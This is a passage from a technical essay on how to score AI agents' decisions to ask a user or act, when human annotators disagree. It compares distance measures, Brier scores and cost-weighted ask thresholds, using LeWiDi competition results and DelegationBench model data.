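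The two kinds of question, asking for permission and asking for a missing fact, are harder to place on the scale. Both fall between acting and refusing, but neither is clearly closer to acting. If the evaluator puts acting at 0, permission at 1 and the missing fact at 2, the penalty for acting is twice as large when people wanted the agent to ask for a missing fact as when they wanted it to ask for permission. Swapping the two positions reverses this, and the votes don't show which order is right.

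An evaluator can avoid placing the responses on a line by setting the distance between each pair directly. The two kinds of question could each be one step from acting and from refusing, and some distance *d* from each other. Setting *d* to 0 ignores the difference between "Which file do you mean?" and "May I delete this file?" Setting it to 1 treats asking the wrong kind of question as just as bad as not asking. DelegationBench's annotators don't offer much help in choosing *d*. On the 59 scenarios where all three student annotators wanted the agent to hold back, the 95% interval for their chance-corrected agreement about the reason runs from .007 to .415, so they may have agreed barely more than chance. It would probably be better to score acting against everything else, then report separately how often the agent asked the right kind of question. With only two responses one step apart,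 the Wasserstein distance is half the Manhattan distance, so it adds no information.

Wasserstein distance is most useful for graded answers, such as those on the 0-to-3 scale that Cheng and colleagues used. Two votes of 0 and two of 3 have the same average as two votes of 1 and two of 2, but the Wasserstein distance between the two sets is 1, because each vote has to move one step.

### From cross-entropy to Manhattan and Wasserstein

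The Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) competitions have tested several of these measures on a large scale. Teams receive texts with every annotator's label, train a system, and predict the labels on new texts. The first competition, in 2021, scored the predicted proportions with cross-entropy and the most likely label with F1, a common accuracy measure that balances false alarms against missed cases. For the second, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) made cross-entropy the main measure and gave F1 only as extra information, because they did not want to assume a single truth for tasks such as detecting offensive language.

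Cross-entropy was hard to interpret even there, because its lowest possible value is the entropy of the votes rather than zero, and that entropy is higher when people disagree more. In the example above, an agent that matched the two-to-one vote exactly would score 0.637. An agent that asks in only three runs out of five when everybody wants it to ask would score 0.511, which looks better even though its choices are much further from the votes. The competition's best score was 0.185 on a set of conversations where annotators agreed fully on 86% of items, and 0.472 on a set of tweets where they agreed fully on 42%. Those figures don't show that the systems handled the conversations better, because even perfect predictions would score differently on the two datasets. Leonardelli and colleagues therefore warned against comparing scores across datasets.

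They also noted that cross-entropy is asymmetric. If two-thirds of the votes are for asking and the agent always asks, the score is infinite. If all the votes are for asking and the agent asks two-thirds of the time, the score is 0.405, even though the agent and the votes differ by one-third in both cases. The competition's baseline gave every text in a dataset the same all-or-nothing prediction, yet its scores were finite, between 2.7 and 8.9, so the scoring software presumably replaced the zeros with a small number.

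Rizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively in several ways, and that Manhattan distance and Euclidean distance (the square root of the Brier score on a single case) suit tasks with two labels better. They were less confident about tasks with more labels, where none of the measures they analyzed gave entirely fair comparisons. For the third competition, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, dropped cross-entropy and used Manhattan distance for two datasets with unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for two with rating scales.

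Rating scales show why a metric should account for the order of the possible answers. One dataset asks how closely two questions paraphrase each other, on a scale from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the four annotators answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. If all four had answered 4, predictions of 3 and −5 would have the same Manhattan distance from the votes, but Wasserstein distances of 1 and 9. But the maximum Wasserstein distance depends on the scale, so Wasserstein scores can't be compared across datasets.

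Manhattan distance has a drawback of its own when there are few votes per case. Suppose 90% of a population would want the agent to ask, and the evaluator draws three people at random for each of many such cases. With enough runs to measure the ask rates exactly, two agents would get these average scores:

| | Manhattan distance | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that asks 90% of the time | 0.292 | 0.060 |
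| Agent that always asks | 0.200 | 0.080 |

Manhattan distance gives a better score to the agent that always asks than to the one that matches the population exactly, because 73% of such panels are unanimous for asking. The average absolute gap is smallest at the median panel result, 100%, while the average squared gap and cross-entropy are smallest at the mean, 90%. Proper scoring rules are measures that give the best expected score to the true proportions. The Brier score is one of them and, unlike cross-entropy, never becomes infinite. It is therefore a better choice for ranking agents with panels of three to five people, though Manhattan distance is easier to explain to readers.

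### Predicting each annotator's answer

The second task in the 2025 competition was to predict each annotator's answer. For unordered labels, the score is the share of annotators whose answer the system got wrong. For rating scales, it is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the length of the scale.

Fifteen teams entered. The table compares the best result on each dataset with a baseline that gave every text the most frequent answer, or set of proportions, from the training data. Lower is better throughout:

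| Dataset | Measure for proportions | Best | Baseline | Best on individuals | Baseline on individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference, three labels | Manhattan | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

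On the irony dataset, the best system's predicted share was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. It mispredicted 28.9% of individual answers, and the baseline mispredicted 31.6%. No other team predicted individual answers significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators, 506, made the task harder. This can't be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm dataset had 872 annotators, who each gave fewer labels, and four teams beat the baseline on it.

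The results on paraphrase and inference look much better, but those datasets were easier because the same four people labelled everything and wrote explanations of their answers, which the three leading systems used. An agent deciding whether to ask a user would rarely have an explanation of that user's preference about the action.

Predicting individual answers also helped systems predict proportions. The top three systems overall predicted each annotator's answer, then counted the answers to get the proportions. The winner, Opt-ICL, showed a language model as many of an annotator's earlier answers as possible before having it predict the next one. Those examples produced large gains, while adding demographic details such as age and gender made a negligible difference. A smaller model from another team did benefit from annotators' nationality and ethnicity, so demographic details may matter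 more when a system can make less use of past answers.

Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore didn't test how well systems predict the judgments of people they have no history for, such as an agent's new user.

A similar task for ask-or-act decisions would be to predict each DelegationBench student's answers from their answers on other scenarios. Copying the other students' answers would be a strong baseline. When two students gave the same response, the third agreed between 73.8% and 79.8% of the time, depending on which student was the third. A system that predicts individuals would need to beat this baseline to show that it had learned something about a particular person.

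Comparing an agent's runs with individual answers can also reverse the ranking that the distances give. In the two-to-one vote, if one run and one annotator are chosen at random, agent A disagrees with the annotator 33.3% of the time, B 46.7% and C 66.7%. B had the lowest score on all five distances because its proportions are closest to the votes, but A is less likely to disagree with a randomly chosen annotator because it always does what the majority wants. An evaluator should decide before seeing the results whether matching the proportions or agreeing with individuals matters.

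### Soft accuracy and soft F1

Distances don't have the everyday meaning of an accuracy figure. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, adapted accuracy so that it works on proportions. They took the idea from remote sensing, where one patch of a satellite image might be part land and part water, so a classifier can be partly right. Soft accuracy adds up the overlap between the two sets of proportions:

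soft accuracy = Σ min(p_k, q_k), averaged over cases

Agent A's overlap with the two-to-one vote is 0.667, B's is 0.933 and C's is 0.333. Soft accuracy is the proportion of the human judgments that the agent's proportions reproduce. If everyone agrees and the agent always gives the same answer, soft accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Other researchers have multiplied p_k by q_k instead of taking the smaller of the two, but then an exact match on a divided case scores below 1, such as 0.556 for the two-to-one vote.

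Soft accuracy always equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance, so it ranks agents in the same order and has the same weakness with small panels. Its advantage is that readers can interpret it without a formula.

Soft macro F1 makes a bigger difference. The evaluator calculates a separate score for each response and averages the scores, so rare responses count as much as common ones:

soft F1 for response k = 2 Σ min(p_k, q_k) / Σ (p_k + q_k), with both sums taken over all cases

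Suppose a benchmark consists mostly of routine actions, and only 5% of the votes are for asking. An agent that always acts has a soft accuracy of 95%. Its F1 is 0.974 for acting but zero for asking, so its macro F1 is 0.487. Macro F1 would therefore reveal the weakness of a constant policy that scores very well on soft accuracy.

Giving every response equal weight is risky when one is rare because the benchmark hardly tests it. Only 23 of DelegationBench's 468 votes are for refusing, and one student cast 12 of them. An agent that matched the votes perfectly, except that it asked for permission wherever people voted to refuse, would have a soft accuracy of 95.1% but a soft macro F1 of about 0.74. Those 23 votes would therefore lower its F1 by about a quarter. Pochampally reports no separate rates for any response with fewer than ten majority labels, a sensible rule that would exclude both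 refusals and questions about missing facts. Scoring only whether the agent acts would also avoid the problem.

Kurniawan and colleagues compared six measures and 14 training methods on six datasets. They report that their soft measure correlated better with human preference than the others, but describe the correlation as modest. One alternative was entropy correlation, which Kohli used to test whether a model identifies the contested items. Entropy correlation isn't enough by itself to score ask-or-act decisions. An agent would get a perfect correlation if it asked in 10% of runs when 90% of people wanted a question, and in 90% of runs when 10% did, because it would be exactly as divided as the annotators on every case.

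### DelegationBench's Brier scores

Pochampally compared each model's proportions over five runs with the three students' votes on all 156 scenarios. Act bias in the table is the share of runs in which the model acts minus the share of votes for acting:

| Model | Brier score | Agreement with majority | Same answer in all five runs | Act bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | .336 | 73.4% | 76.3% | −.018 |
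| Gemini 3.6 Flash | .415 | 71.9% | 91.0% | +.032 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | .455 | 58.7% | 52.6% | +.088 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | .463 | 68.7% | 91.7% | +.109 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | .545 | 60.4% | 84.6% | +.136 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | .546 | 65.5% | 93.6% | +.127 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .547 | 60.0% | 80.1% | +.127 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | .599 | 54.5% | 68.6% | +.191 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | .599 | 58.1% | 87.8% | +.208 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .648 | 50.6% | 66.0% | +.204 |

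The ranking by Brier score is close to the one based on majority labels, with a correlation of .855. An evaluator who only wanted to order these ten models would have learned nearly the same thing from the majority labels. Most of the difference comes from Qwen, which ranks seventh by majority agreement and third by Brier score. Without Qwen, the correlation rises to about .97. The 2023 LeWiDi rankings by cross-entropy and F1 were also fairly similar overall, although the two measures were only weakly correlated on the items where annotators disagreed most.

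Qwen's jump is easier to understand if we expand the square in the Brier score:

Brier = Σ q_k² − 2 Σ p_k q_k + Σ p_k²

The first term measures the model's consistency and equals 1 when the model gives the same answer every time. The middle sum is the chance that a random run matches a random student. The last term depends only on the votes and averages .771 for every model. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by agreeing with people more often or by varying its answers more. Averaged over the three students, Qwen matches a student in 55.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 56.3%. Qwen's Brier score is better by .144 only because its answers vary more.

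If we take the most frequent of Qwen's five answers on each scenario, its agreement with the majority rises from 58.7% to 65.8%, which would put it fourth. But a user normally gets only one run.

Varying the answers can improve an agent's Brier score even when the agent ignores the scenario. Over five runs per scenario, an agent that tosses a fair coin between acting and asking for permission has an expected Brier score of .497, better than six of the ten models. It would agree with the majority in only 47% of runs, fewer than any of them. Evaluators who report Brier scores should include a coin-tossing baseline as well as the constant policies, which do badly on this measure (.873 for always acting and .920 for always asking permission).

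A consistent agent can still score fairly well, though. One that always gave the majority answer, and repeated any one of the students' answers on each of the seven scenarios without a majority, would score .130. Real models are much further from the votes, mostly because they so often choose responses that few or none of the students chose. This is also why majority labels and soft labels produce such similar rankings here. The choice between them would matter more for models that nearly always agreed with the majority.

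Every model's Brier score, like its agreement with the majority, is worse on the split scenarios than on the unanimous ones. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because a model that always gave the minority's answer on split scenarios would score .889 on them, which is better than the 2 it would score by always giving the wrong answer on unanimous ones. The models do worse on split scenarios because they go against the majority more often there.

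The models with the best Brier scores also have overall rates of acting closest to the students'. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate is almost exactly the same as theirs, and Sol's is about 21 percentage points higher. Pochampally finds that this similarity explains the level of the scores but not the whole ranking. He also calculated the rank correlation between each model's rate of acting and the vote share, to see whether models act more on the scenarios where more students would act. It ranged from .252 to .639. The correlation isn't affected by a model's general tendency to act, but with only five runs and three votes per scenario, so many scenarios are tied that he doesn't treat it as a separate measure of ability.

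The order of the answer options also affects the Brier score. On 48 of the scenarios, varying the order improved every model's score, by between .002 (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and .248 (GPT-OSS-20B). For comparison, the best and worst models in the main study differ by only .312. Some of the improvement could have come from less consistent answers, since a model that favors whichever option comes first will give different answers when the order changes. But agreement with the majority also rose for eight of the ten models, which inconsistency alone wouldn't explain.

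## Deciding whether the agent should copy the votes

An agent that asks exactly as often as people vote for asking gets the best possible score on all five distances. Suppose two-thirds of annotators want a question before the agent permanently deletes the thumbnail. The agent with the best score asks in two-thirds of its runs and deletes the file without asking in the rest. Every annotator voted for either asking or acting, so none voted for an agent that chooses at random, and a user with either preference would probably be unhappy with one.

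### Matching the votes and choosing well

Imagine that the agent serves one user, picked at random from the population. The user wants a question with probability *h*, and the agent asks with probability *q*. They disagree if the user wants a question and the agent acts, or if the user wants action and the agent asks:

chance of disagreement = h(1 − q) + (1 − h)q = h − (2h − 1)q

When *h* is above one half, 2h − 1 is positive, so every increase in *q* reduces disagreement and the best ask rate is 1. When *h* is below one half, the best ask rate is 0. If people divide exactly evenly, every ask rate gives 50%. Mixing the two responses never beats the better of them. (This treats both errors as equally bad. Unequal costs change how large *h* must be before asking is better, but mixing still doesn't help.)

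| Ask share *h* | Disagreement if the agent follows the majority | Disagreement if it copies the votes | Brier score for following the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 40% | 48% | 0.320 |
| 2/3 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 0.222 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 37.5% | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 0.020 |

In every row, copying the votes has a Brier score of zero but produces more disagreement than following the majority. The difference peaks at 12.5 percentage points, when three-quarters of people want a question. Close to unanimity the difference is small, but copying the votes still produces almost twice as much disagreement.

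### Consistent agents on DelegationBench

As we saw, an agent that always gives the students' majority answer on DelegationBench gets a Brier score of .130, not zero. It scores 0 on the 79 unanimous scenarios. On each of the 70 scenarios with a 2–1 vote, it is off by a third on two responses, so it scores (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.222. On the seven three-way splits it can only repeat one student's answer, for a score of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.667. Its average is therefore

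(79 × 0 + 70 × 0.222 + 7 × 0.667) / 156 = 0.130

An agent that gives the same answer in every run can't do better than giving the majority answer, because that is the closest single answer to the votes. If the evaluator groups the answers into acting and everything else, the minimum for such an agent is 0.076, because the votes are split in 53 scenarios.

The table compares this agent with one that copies the students' votes exactly, and with the best and worst of the ten models:

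| | Brier score | Agreement with a randomly chosen student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the votes | 0 | 77.1% |
| Always gives the majority answer | .130 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | .336 | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .648 | 49.0% |

The models are still far from .130, but a consistent agent that reached it could improve its score only by becoming less predictable.

Randomness already distorts some comparisons between models, because some vary their answers much more than others. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna have almost the same Brier score (.546 and .547), but Opus agrees with a randomly chosen student 60.1% of the time and Luna only 57.2%. Opus's higher agreement improves its Brier score by .057 relative to Luna's, but Luna's more varied answers offset .056 of that. Qwen ranks third because its answers vary, and would have ranked eighth if Pochampally had ranked the models by their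 average agreement with the three students.

This might be acceptable if these models varied their answers mainly where people disagree, but they repeat their answers about as often on the split scenarios as on the unanimous ones.

*Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024) tested how randomness alone affects the match between a model's judgments and people's. GPT-3.5, an old model by now, judged whether texts were offensive or abusive, ten times per text at each of three temperatures. The texts came from three datasets in the 2023 LeWiDi competition, 101 from each. On tweets, where annotators often disagreed, raising the temperature from near 0 to 2 reduced the Manhattan distance between the model's distribution and the annotators' from 0.51 to 0.44. On conversations, where annotators mostly agreed, it increased the distance from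 0.15 to 0.20. With so few texts, some of this could be chance. But we would expect noise to bring an overconfident model closer to annotators who often disagree, even though a higher temperature gives the model no more information about the tweets.

### Forecasting the votes

Whether an agent should copy the votes depends on what the evaluator wants from it:

| Aim | What the agent provides | Suitable score |
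| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast how people would vote | A stated proportion | Brier score against the vote shares |
| Decide for an unknown user | One choice | Disagreement with a randomly chosen person |
| Decide for a known user | One choice, based on what the agent knows about the user | Disagreement with that user's own answers |

A developer might want a forecast for choosing an agent's default settings. The Brier score suits this aim, but the agent should state its forecast rather than match how often it asks to the forecast. It can predict that 67% of users would want a question and still ask every time.

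The winning system in the 2025 LeWiDi competition kept these two steps separate. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes how the system used a language model to estimate the probability of every answer each annotator might give. To predict one annotator's yes-or-no answer, the system submitted the most probable one. For a rating, it submitted the median, which minimizes the expected distance from the annotator's actual rating. To predict the proportions for the whole group, it averaged the probabilities across annotators. On two datasets, it also mixed in the single answers predicted for each annotator, because this had worked better in development.

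A better forecast can still lead to a worse decision. Suppose 45% of people want the agent to ask a question. A model that forecasts 55% has a better Brier score (0.02) than one that forecasts 5% (0.32). But if each follows its predicted majority, the first asks and disagrees with 55% of people, while the second acts and disagrees with 45%. An evaluator who cares about decisions should therefore score them directly.

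A model's probability is also easy to misread. If a model gives asking a probability of 67%, it could mean that about two-thirds of people would want a question, or that the model has a two-thirds chance of being right that a question is needed. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) calls these readings human label variation and model confidence, and notes that researchers use the same probabilities for both, although each needs a different test. To test confidence, an evaluator collects many answers that the model gave with 90% probability and checks that about 90% are correct. To test a forecast of human variation, the evaluator compares the probabilities with the vote shares on each case.

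When a model reports 50%, that can be a confident prediction that people would split evenly over a deletion, or it can reflect uncertainty about what they would want. Baan and colleagues recommend using the model's probabilities for human variation and estimating the chance of error separately, for instance with another model trained to predict mistakes. Repeated runs are ambiguous in the same way. If an agent asks in three runs out of five, we can't tell whether that reflects a real division among users or the agent is just unreliable on that scenario.

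The wrong test can also make a perfect forecast look bad. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) considered an imaginary model that knows the exact vote shares on part of ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 labels per item. Its most probable answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only about 75% because people disagree. A standard test that compares confidence with accuracy gives it an error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 for a real language model they had trained. When they rescaled the real model's probabilities, its error on this test fell to 0.03, but its average gap from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. An evaluator who asks an agent to forecast votes should therefore not check those forecasts against majority labels.

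### Deciding for an unknown user

When the agent knows nothing about its user, the evaluator can score it by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator. An agent can't improve this score just by varying its answers. The average over five runs estimates the risk for a user who gets only one run. The evaluator should also report the best achievable result. On DelegationBench, that is 82.1% agreement with a randomly chosen student, because the students don't always agree.

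Some researchers want models to reproduce the spread of opinion. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely as a chosen population to give each response. As *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, a model should express an opinion 70% of the time if 70% of the population holds it.

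The best argument for having an agent copy the votes is that following the majority can shut out a minority completely. An agent with millions of users that always asks before deleting imposes one rule on all of them, including the third who would rather it deleted without asking. An agent that copies the votes gives some of that third what they want. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same algorithm, increases unfairness.

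But each user receives only one of the agent's draws. Suppose 900 people use the agent once each, and 600 of them want a question. If the agent can't tell them apart, the expected numbers who get what they want are:

| | Of the 600 who want a question | Of the 300 who want action | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always asks | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Copies the votes | 400 | 100 | 500 |

Copying the votes satisfies 100 people in the minority and disappoints 200 in the majority. Those 100 get what they want only by chance, and the other 200 people in the minority still get a question they didn't want.

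A one-in-three chance may be fairer than no chance, especially for people who are repeatedly in the minority, and this is a reasonable objection to majority rule. But a lottery makes sense when there isn't enough of something for everyone. There is no such shortage here, because the agent could ask the 600 and act for the 300 if it knew who they were.

The monoculture argument is also weaker here than in hiring, where an applicant rejected by one employer's software may be accepted by another's if the two differ. If an agent deletes a user's file without asking, that user doesn't benefit from someone else's agent having asked.

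Random choices also make the agent hard to rely on. A developer could reduce this problem by drawing once per user and keeping the result, which would give each person a consistent agent while the overall proportions still matched the votes. But we would still expect 400 of the 900 to have the wrong kind of agent. Copying also reproduces dangerous opinions. If one person in twenty would let an agent permanently delete a thesis without asking, an agent that copies the votes will do so in one run in twenty. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that proportional output can include harmful responses, and suggest limiting it to responses that count as reasonable. They also say that randomness is undesirable when a model's behavior needs tight control. They mostly describe simulating a population, such as trying out a survey before giving it to people, and copying the votes makes much more sense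 there.

### Deciding for a known user

If the user has told the agent not to ask about files in Downloads, strangers' votes hardly matter. More often the agent has only a few past answers to go on. A simple way to combine these with the votes is

estimated chance that the user wants a question = (k·h + a) / (k + n)

Here *n* is the number of similar past cases in which the user's wishes are known, *a* is the number in which they wanted a question, and *k* is the number of the user's own answers that the crowd's votes are worth. Suppose *h* is 2/3 and *k* is 3. With no history, the estimate is 67% and the agent should ask. If the user didn't want a question in any of four similar cases, the estimate falls to 2/7, or 29%, and the agent should act. The developer can choose *k* by testing which value best predicts answers that the agent hasn't seen. The cases need to be similar, because someone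 who didn't want questions about four thumbnails may well want one about a thesis.

In Sorensen and Choi's system, an annotator's past answers helped much more on some tasks than on others. Cutting the number of past answers in the prompt from about 35 to one raised the error on paraphrase ratings from 0.119 to 0.216. On irony, cutting it from about 16 to one raised the share of wrong predictions only from 28.9% to 30.5%.

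To test whether an agent can tailor its decisions to one person, an evaluator could show it some of one annotator's answers and score it on the rest, much as LeWiDi's individual task does. The possible gain from tailoring on DelegationBench is modest. An agent that makes the same act-or-not choice for all three students must disagree with a randomly chosen student in at least 11.3% of cases, and it can do better only by treating the students differently.

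Scores against the pooled votes can't show whether the agent asks the users who want to be asked. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an invented example with two groups of equal size, which we can adapt to asking. In a cautious group 80% of people want a question, and in a relaxed group 20% do. An agent reverses these rates, asking 20% of the cautious users and 80% of the relaxed ones. It asks half of all users, which exactly matches the pooled vote, but it disagrees with 68% of the people in each group. An agent that always asked the cautious group and always acted for the relaxed one would disagree with only 20% of each.

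## Charging for needless questions and unconfirmed errors

Counting disagreements gives a needless question the same weight as a missed one. An evaluator who thinks one is worse can assign a different penalty to each kind of error and average the penalties over the cases.

### The cost matrix and the ask threshold

The prices fit in a small table, called a cost matrix, with a row for what the user wanted and a column for what the agent did:

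| | Agent acts | Agent asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User wanted it to act | 0 | 1 |
| User wanted a question | *r* | *w* |

The penalty for a needless question is 1, which sets the unit. The penalty for a missed question is *r*, the cost ratio, so if *r* is 4, one missed question is as bad as four needless ones. The penalty for a question the user wanted is *w*, which is above zero because the user still has to read and answer the question, but should usually be less than 1 because the user benefits from being asked.

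If a proportion *h* of people want a question and the agent asks with probability *q*, the average cost is

expected cost = r·h(1 − q) + (1 − h)q + w·hq

We can rearrange this as

expected cost = w·h + (r − w)·h(1 − q) + (1 − h)q

The first term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so it adds the same amount to every agent's score. The only other effect of *w* is to reduce the price of a missed question. If a missed question costs 4 and a wanted one costs 0.2, the evaluator will rank agents in the same order by charging 3.8 for a missed question and nothing for a wanted one. From here on, *r* is the price after this subtraction, which leaves

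expected cost = r·h(1 − q) + (1 − h)q

An agent that always asks pays 1 − h, and one that always acts pays r·h. Asking is therefore cheaper when 1 − h < r·h, which means

h > 1/(1 + r)

This is the *ask threshold*. As with equal costs, an agent gains nothing by mixing the two responses.

| Cost ratio *r* | Ask when more than this share want a question |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
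| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

Following the majority is only right when *r* is 1. When *r* is 4, the agent should ask even if 75% of users would rather it didn't. Of every four users, asking annoys three, for a total penalty of 3, while not asking causes one unwanted deletion, for a penalty of 4.

### Missed questions and unconfirmed errors

With this matrix, the evaluator charges for a missed question whether or not harm follows, and can include the average harm in *r*. If one missed question in ten leads to a wrong deletion, and a wrong deletion is as bad as 30 needless questions, the average harm adds 3 to *r*. The evaluator might add something for overriding the user even when nothing goes wrong. If the agent acts in a simulated environment, the evaluator can charge for the unconfirmed errors that actually happen. The evaluator should then exclude the average harm from *r* to avoid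 counting the same deletion twice.

An evaluator who cares only about outcomes needs a slightly different rule. Let *p* be the probability that the action is wrong, *L* the cost of an unconfirmed error and *k* the cost of any question. If a question always prevents the error, the agent should ask when *k* is less than p·L, or

p > k/L

If an error is as bad as 20 questions, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%. C. K. Chow analyzed a reject rule of the same form in 1970 for machines that read characters. Such a machine could refuse to classify a character for a fixed penalty, and Chow showed that it should refuse when its chance of error exceeds the penalty for refusing divided by the penalty for an error. The threshold is k/L rather than k/(k + L) because a question carries the same penalty whether or not the agent would have been right. This corresponds to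 setting *w* to 1 in the matrix.

In a 1999 paper on software that shares control with its user, Horvitz compared the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing, given the probability that the user has a particular goal. He then added asking the user as a third option, which creates two probability thresholds. The software does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

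Horvitz also co-wrote *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models can apply such a rule when told the costs. The researchers gave models a description of a case and asked for the probability of some event, such as a student dropping out. They then presented the same case, stated what each error would cost, and asked the models to choose between acting and holding. In one example, unnecessary academic support costs 100 and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support when it puts the chance of dropping out above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. Replacing "drops out" with "would want a question" and "offer support" with "ask" gives the ask threshold for *r* = 10. The test used five pairs of costs, with ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 1, 5 and 10. Combined with 200 cases, eight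 ways of wording the costs and two repetitions, these made 16,000 prompts.

The models were small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Before further training, they chose actions that didn't follow from their own stated probabilities, and they changed those probabilities when they were shown the costs, although the evidence was the same. Yamin and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models were fairly coherent. Training the small models on the correct calculation helped substantially, including on subjects and wordings that weren't in the training data. Yamin and colleagues also tested the models with one or both costs replaced by an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The correct response was then to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision, because without both costs there is no threshold.

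Benchmarks such as DelegationBench put models in this position, but the models have to choose anyway. The prompt doesn't include the penalties for needless and missed questions. If an evaluator later scores with *r* = 9, a model may do badly because it assumed a lower ratio, even if it judged correctly what people want. An evaluator who wants to test judgment alone could state the penalties in the prompt. Leaving them out tests whether the model's default suits the evaluator's penalties, which is also worth knowing because users rarely say how much each kind of mistake matters to them.

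### Applying the threshold to three votes

Pochampally's published totals determine how many of the 156 scenarios received each number of votes against acting, so we can work out the cheaper choice for every scenario:

| Votes against acting | Scenarios | Cost of asking | Cost of acting | Asking is cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 3 | 44 | 1 | 0 | never |
| 1 of 3 | 25 | 2/3 | *r*/3 | when *r* is above 2 |
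| 2 of 3 | 28 | 1/3 | 2*r*/3 | when *r* is above 0.5 |
| 3 of 3 | 59 | 0 | *r* | always |

For any *r* between 0.5 and 2, the agent should follow the majority. Above 2, it should ask if even one student wanted it to hold back. This rule reverses the majority's answer on 25 scenarios and lowers the penalty on all of them. At *r* = 4, the average penalty per scenario would be 0.167 under this rule, compared with 0.274 for following the majority.

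With only three votes, the choice with the lowest penalty doesn't change again however high *r* goes. This is a serious limitation for dangerous actions. At *r* = 19, the agent should ask if more than 5% of people want a question, but three votes to act aren't enough to show that the share is below 5%. An evaluator would need 59 people, all voting to act, to rule out a higher share with 95% confidence. The worse a missed question is, the more votes the evaluator needs before penalizing an agent for asking.

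### The ten models at different prices

Although Pochampally doesn't estimate the cost ratio, we can calculate what each model would cost at any given one. The following is arithmetic on the published error rates and the majority labels, not a result from the paper. Of the 149 scenarios with a majority, 69 have a majority for acting and 80 for something else, so

cost per case = (69 × needless-question rate + 80*r* × missed-question rate) / 149

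The needless questions include a few refusals. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite intervenes needlessly on 29.0% of the 69 scenarios (about 20) and acts without confirmation on 20.2% of the other 80 (about 16). If an unconfirmed error counts four times as much as a needless question, its average penalty per scenario is (20.0 + 4 × 16.2)/149 = 0.568.

| | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
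| Always acts | **0.134** | 0.537 | 1.074 | 2.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.142 | 0.289 | 0.485 | 0.877 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.143 | 0.245 | 0.381 | 0.652 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.161 | **0.243** | **0.351** | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.163 | 0.384 | 0.678 | 1.267 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.198 | 0.435 | 0.751 | 1.382 |
| Always asks | 0.463 | 0.463 | 0.463 | **0.463** |

Always acting incurs the lowest penalty when *r* is below about 0.27. Gemini 3.6 Flash has the lowest penalty from there to 0.93, and Flash-Lite from 0.93 to about 3.0. Above 3.0, an agent that always asks beats all ten models. An evaluator who thinks a missed question is five times as bad as a needless one would therefore do better on this benchmark with an agent that asks every time, without judging whether it needs to.

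This result reflects the models' shortcomings more than the merits of always asking. Even at a ratio of 4, an agent could do much better than always asking by acting without asking in the 44 scenarios where every student would have acted. The models ask fewer needless questions, but that doesn't make up for the many wanted questions they fail to ask.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 never have the lowest penalty, although Pochampally lists both, along with the two Gemini models, as Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other model does at least as well on both errors and better on one. Sol qualifies because it has the lowest rate of needless interventions. But an agent that used Gemini 3.6 Flash on a random 83% of cases and simply acted on the rest would match that rate and miss about 38% of the wanted questions, compared with Sol's 54.8%. Sonnet comes much closer to having the lowest penalty,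 and at ratios near 0.27 its penalty is almost identical to that of Gemini 3.6 Flash.

A few changed votes could also move the crossing point between the two Gemini models a long way from 0.93. Flash-Lite makes needless interventions on the equivalent of only about four more scenarios than the other model, and misses questions on about four fewer.

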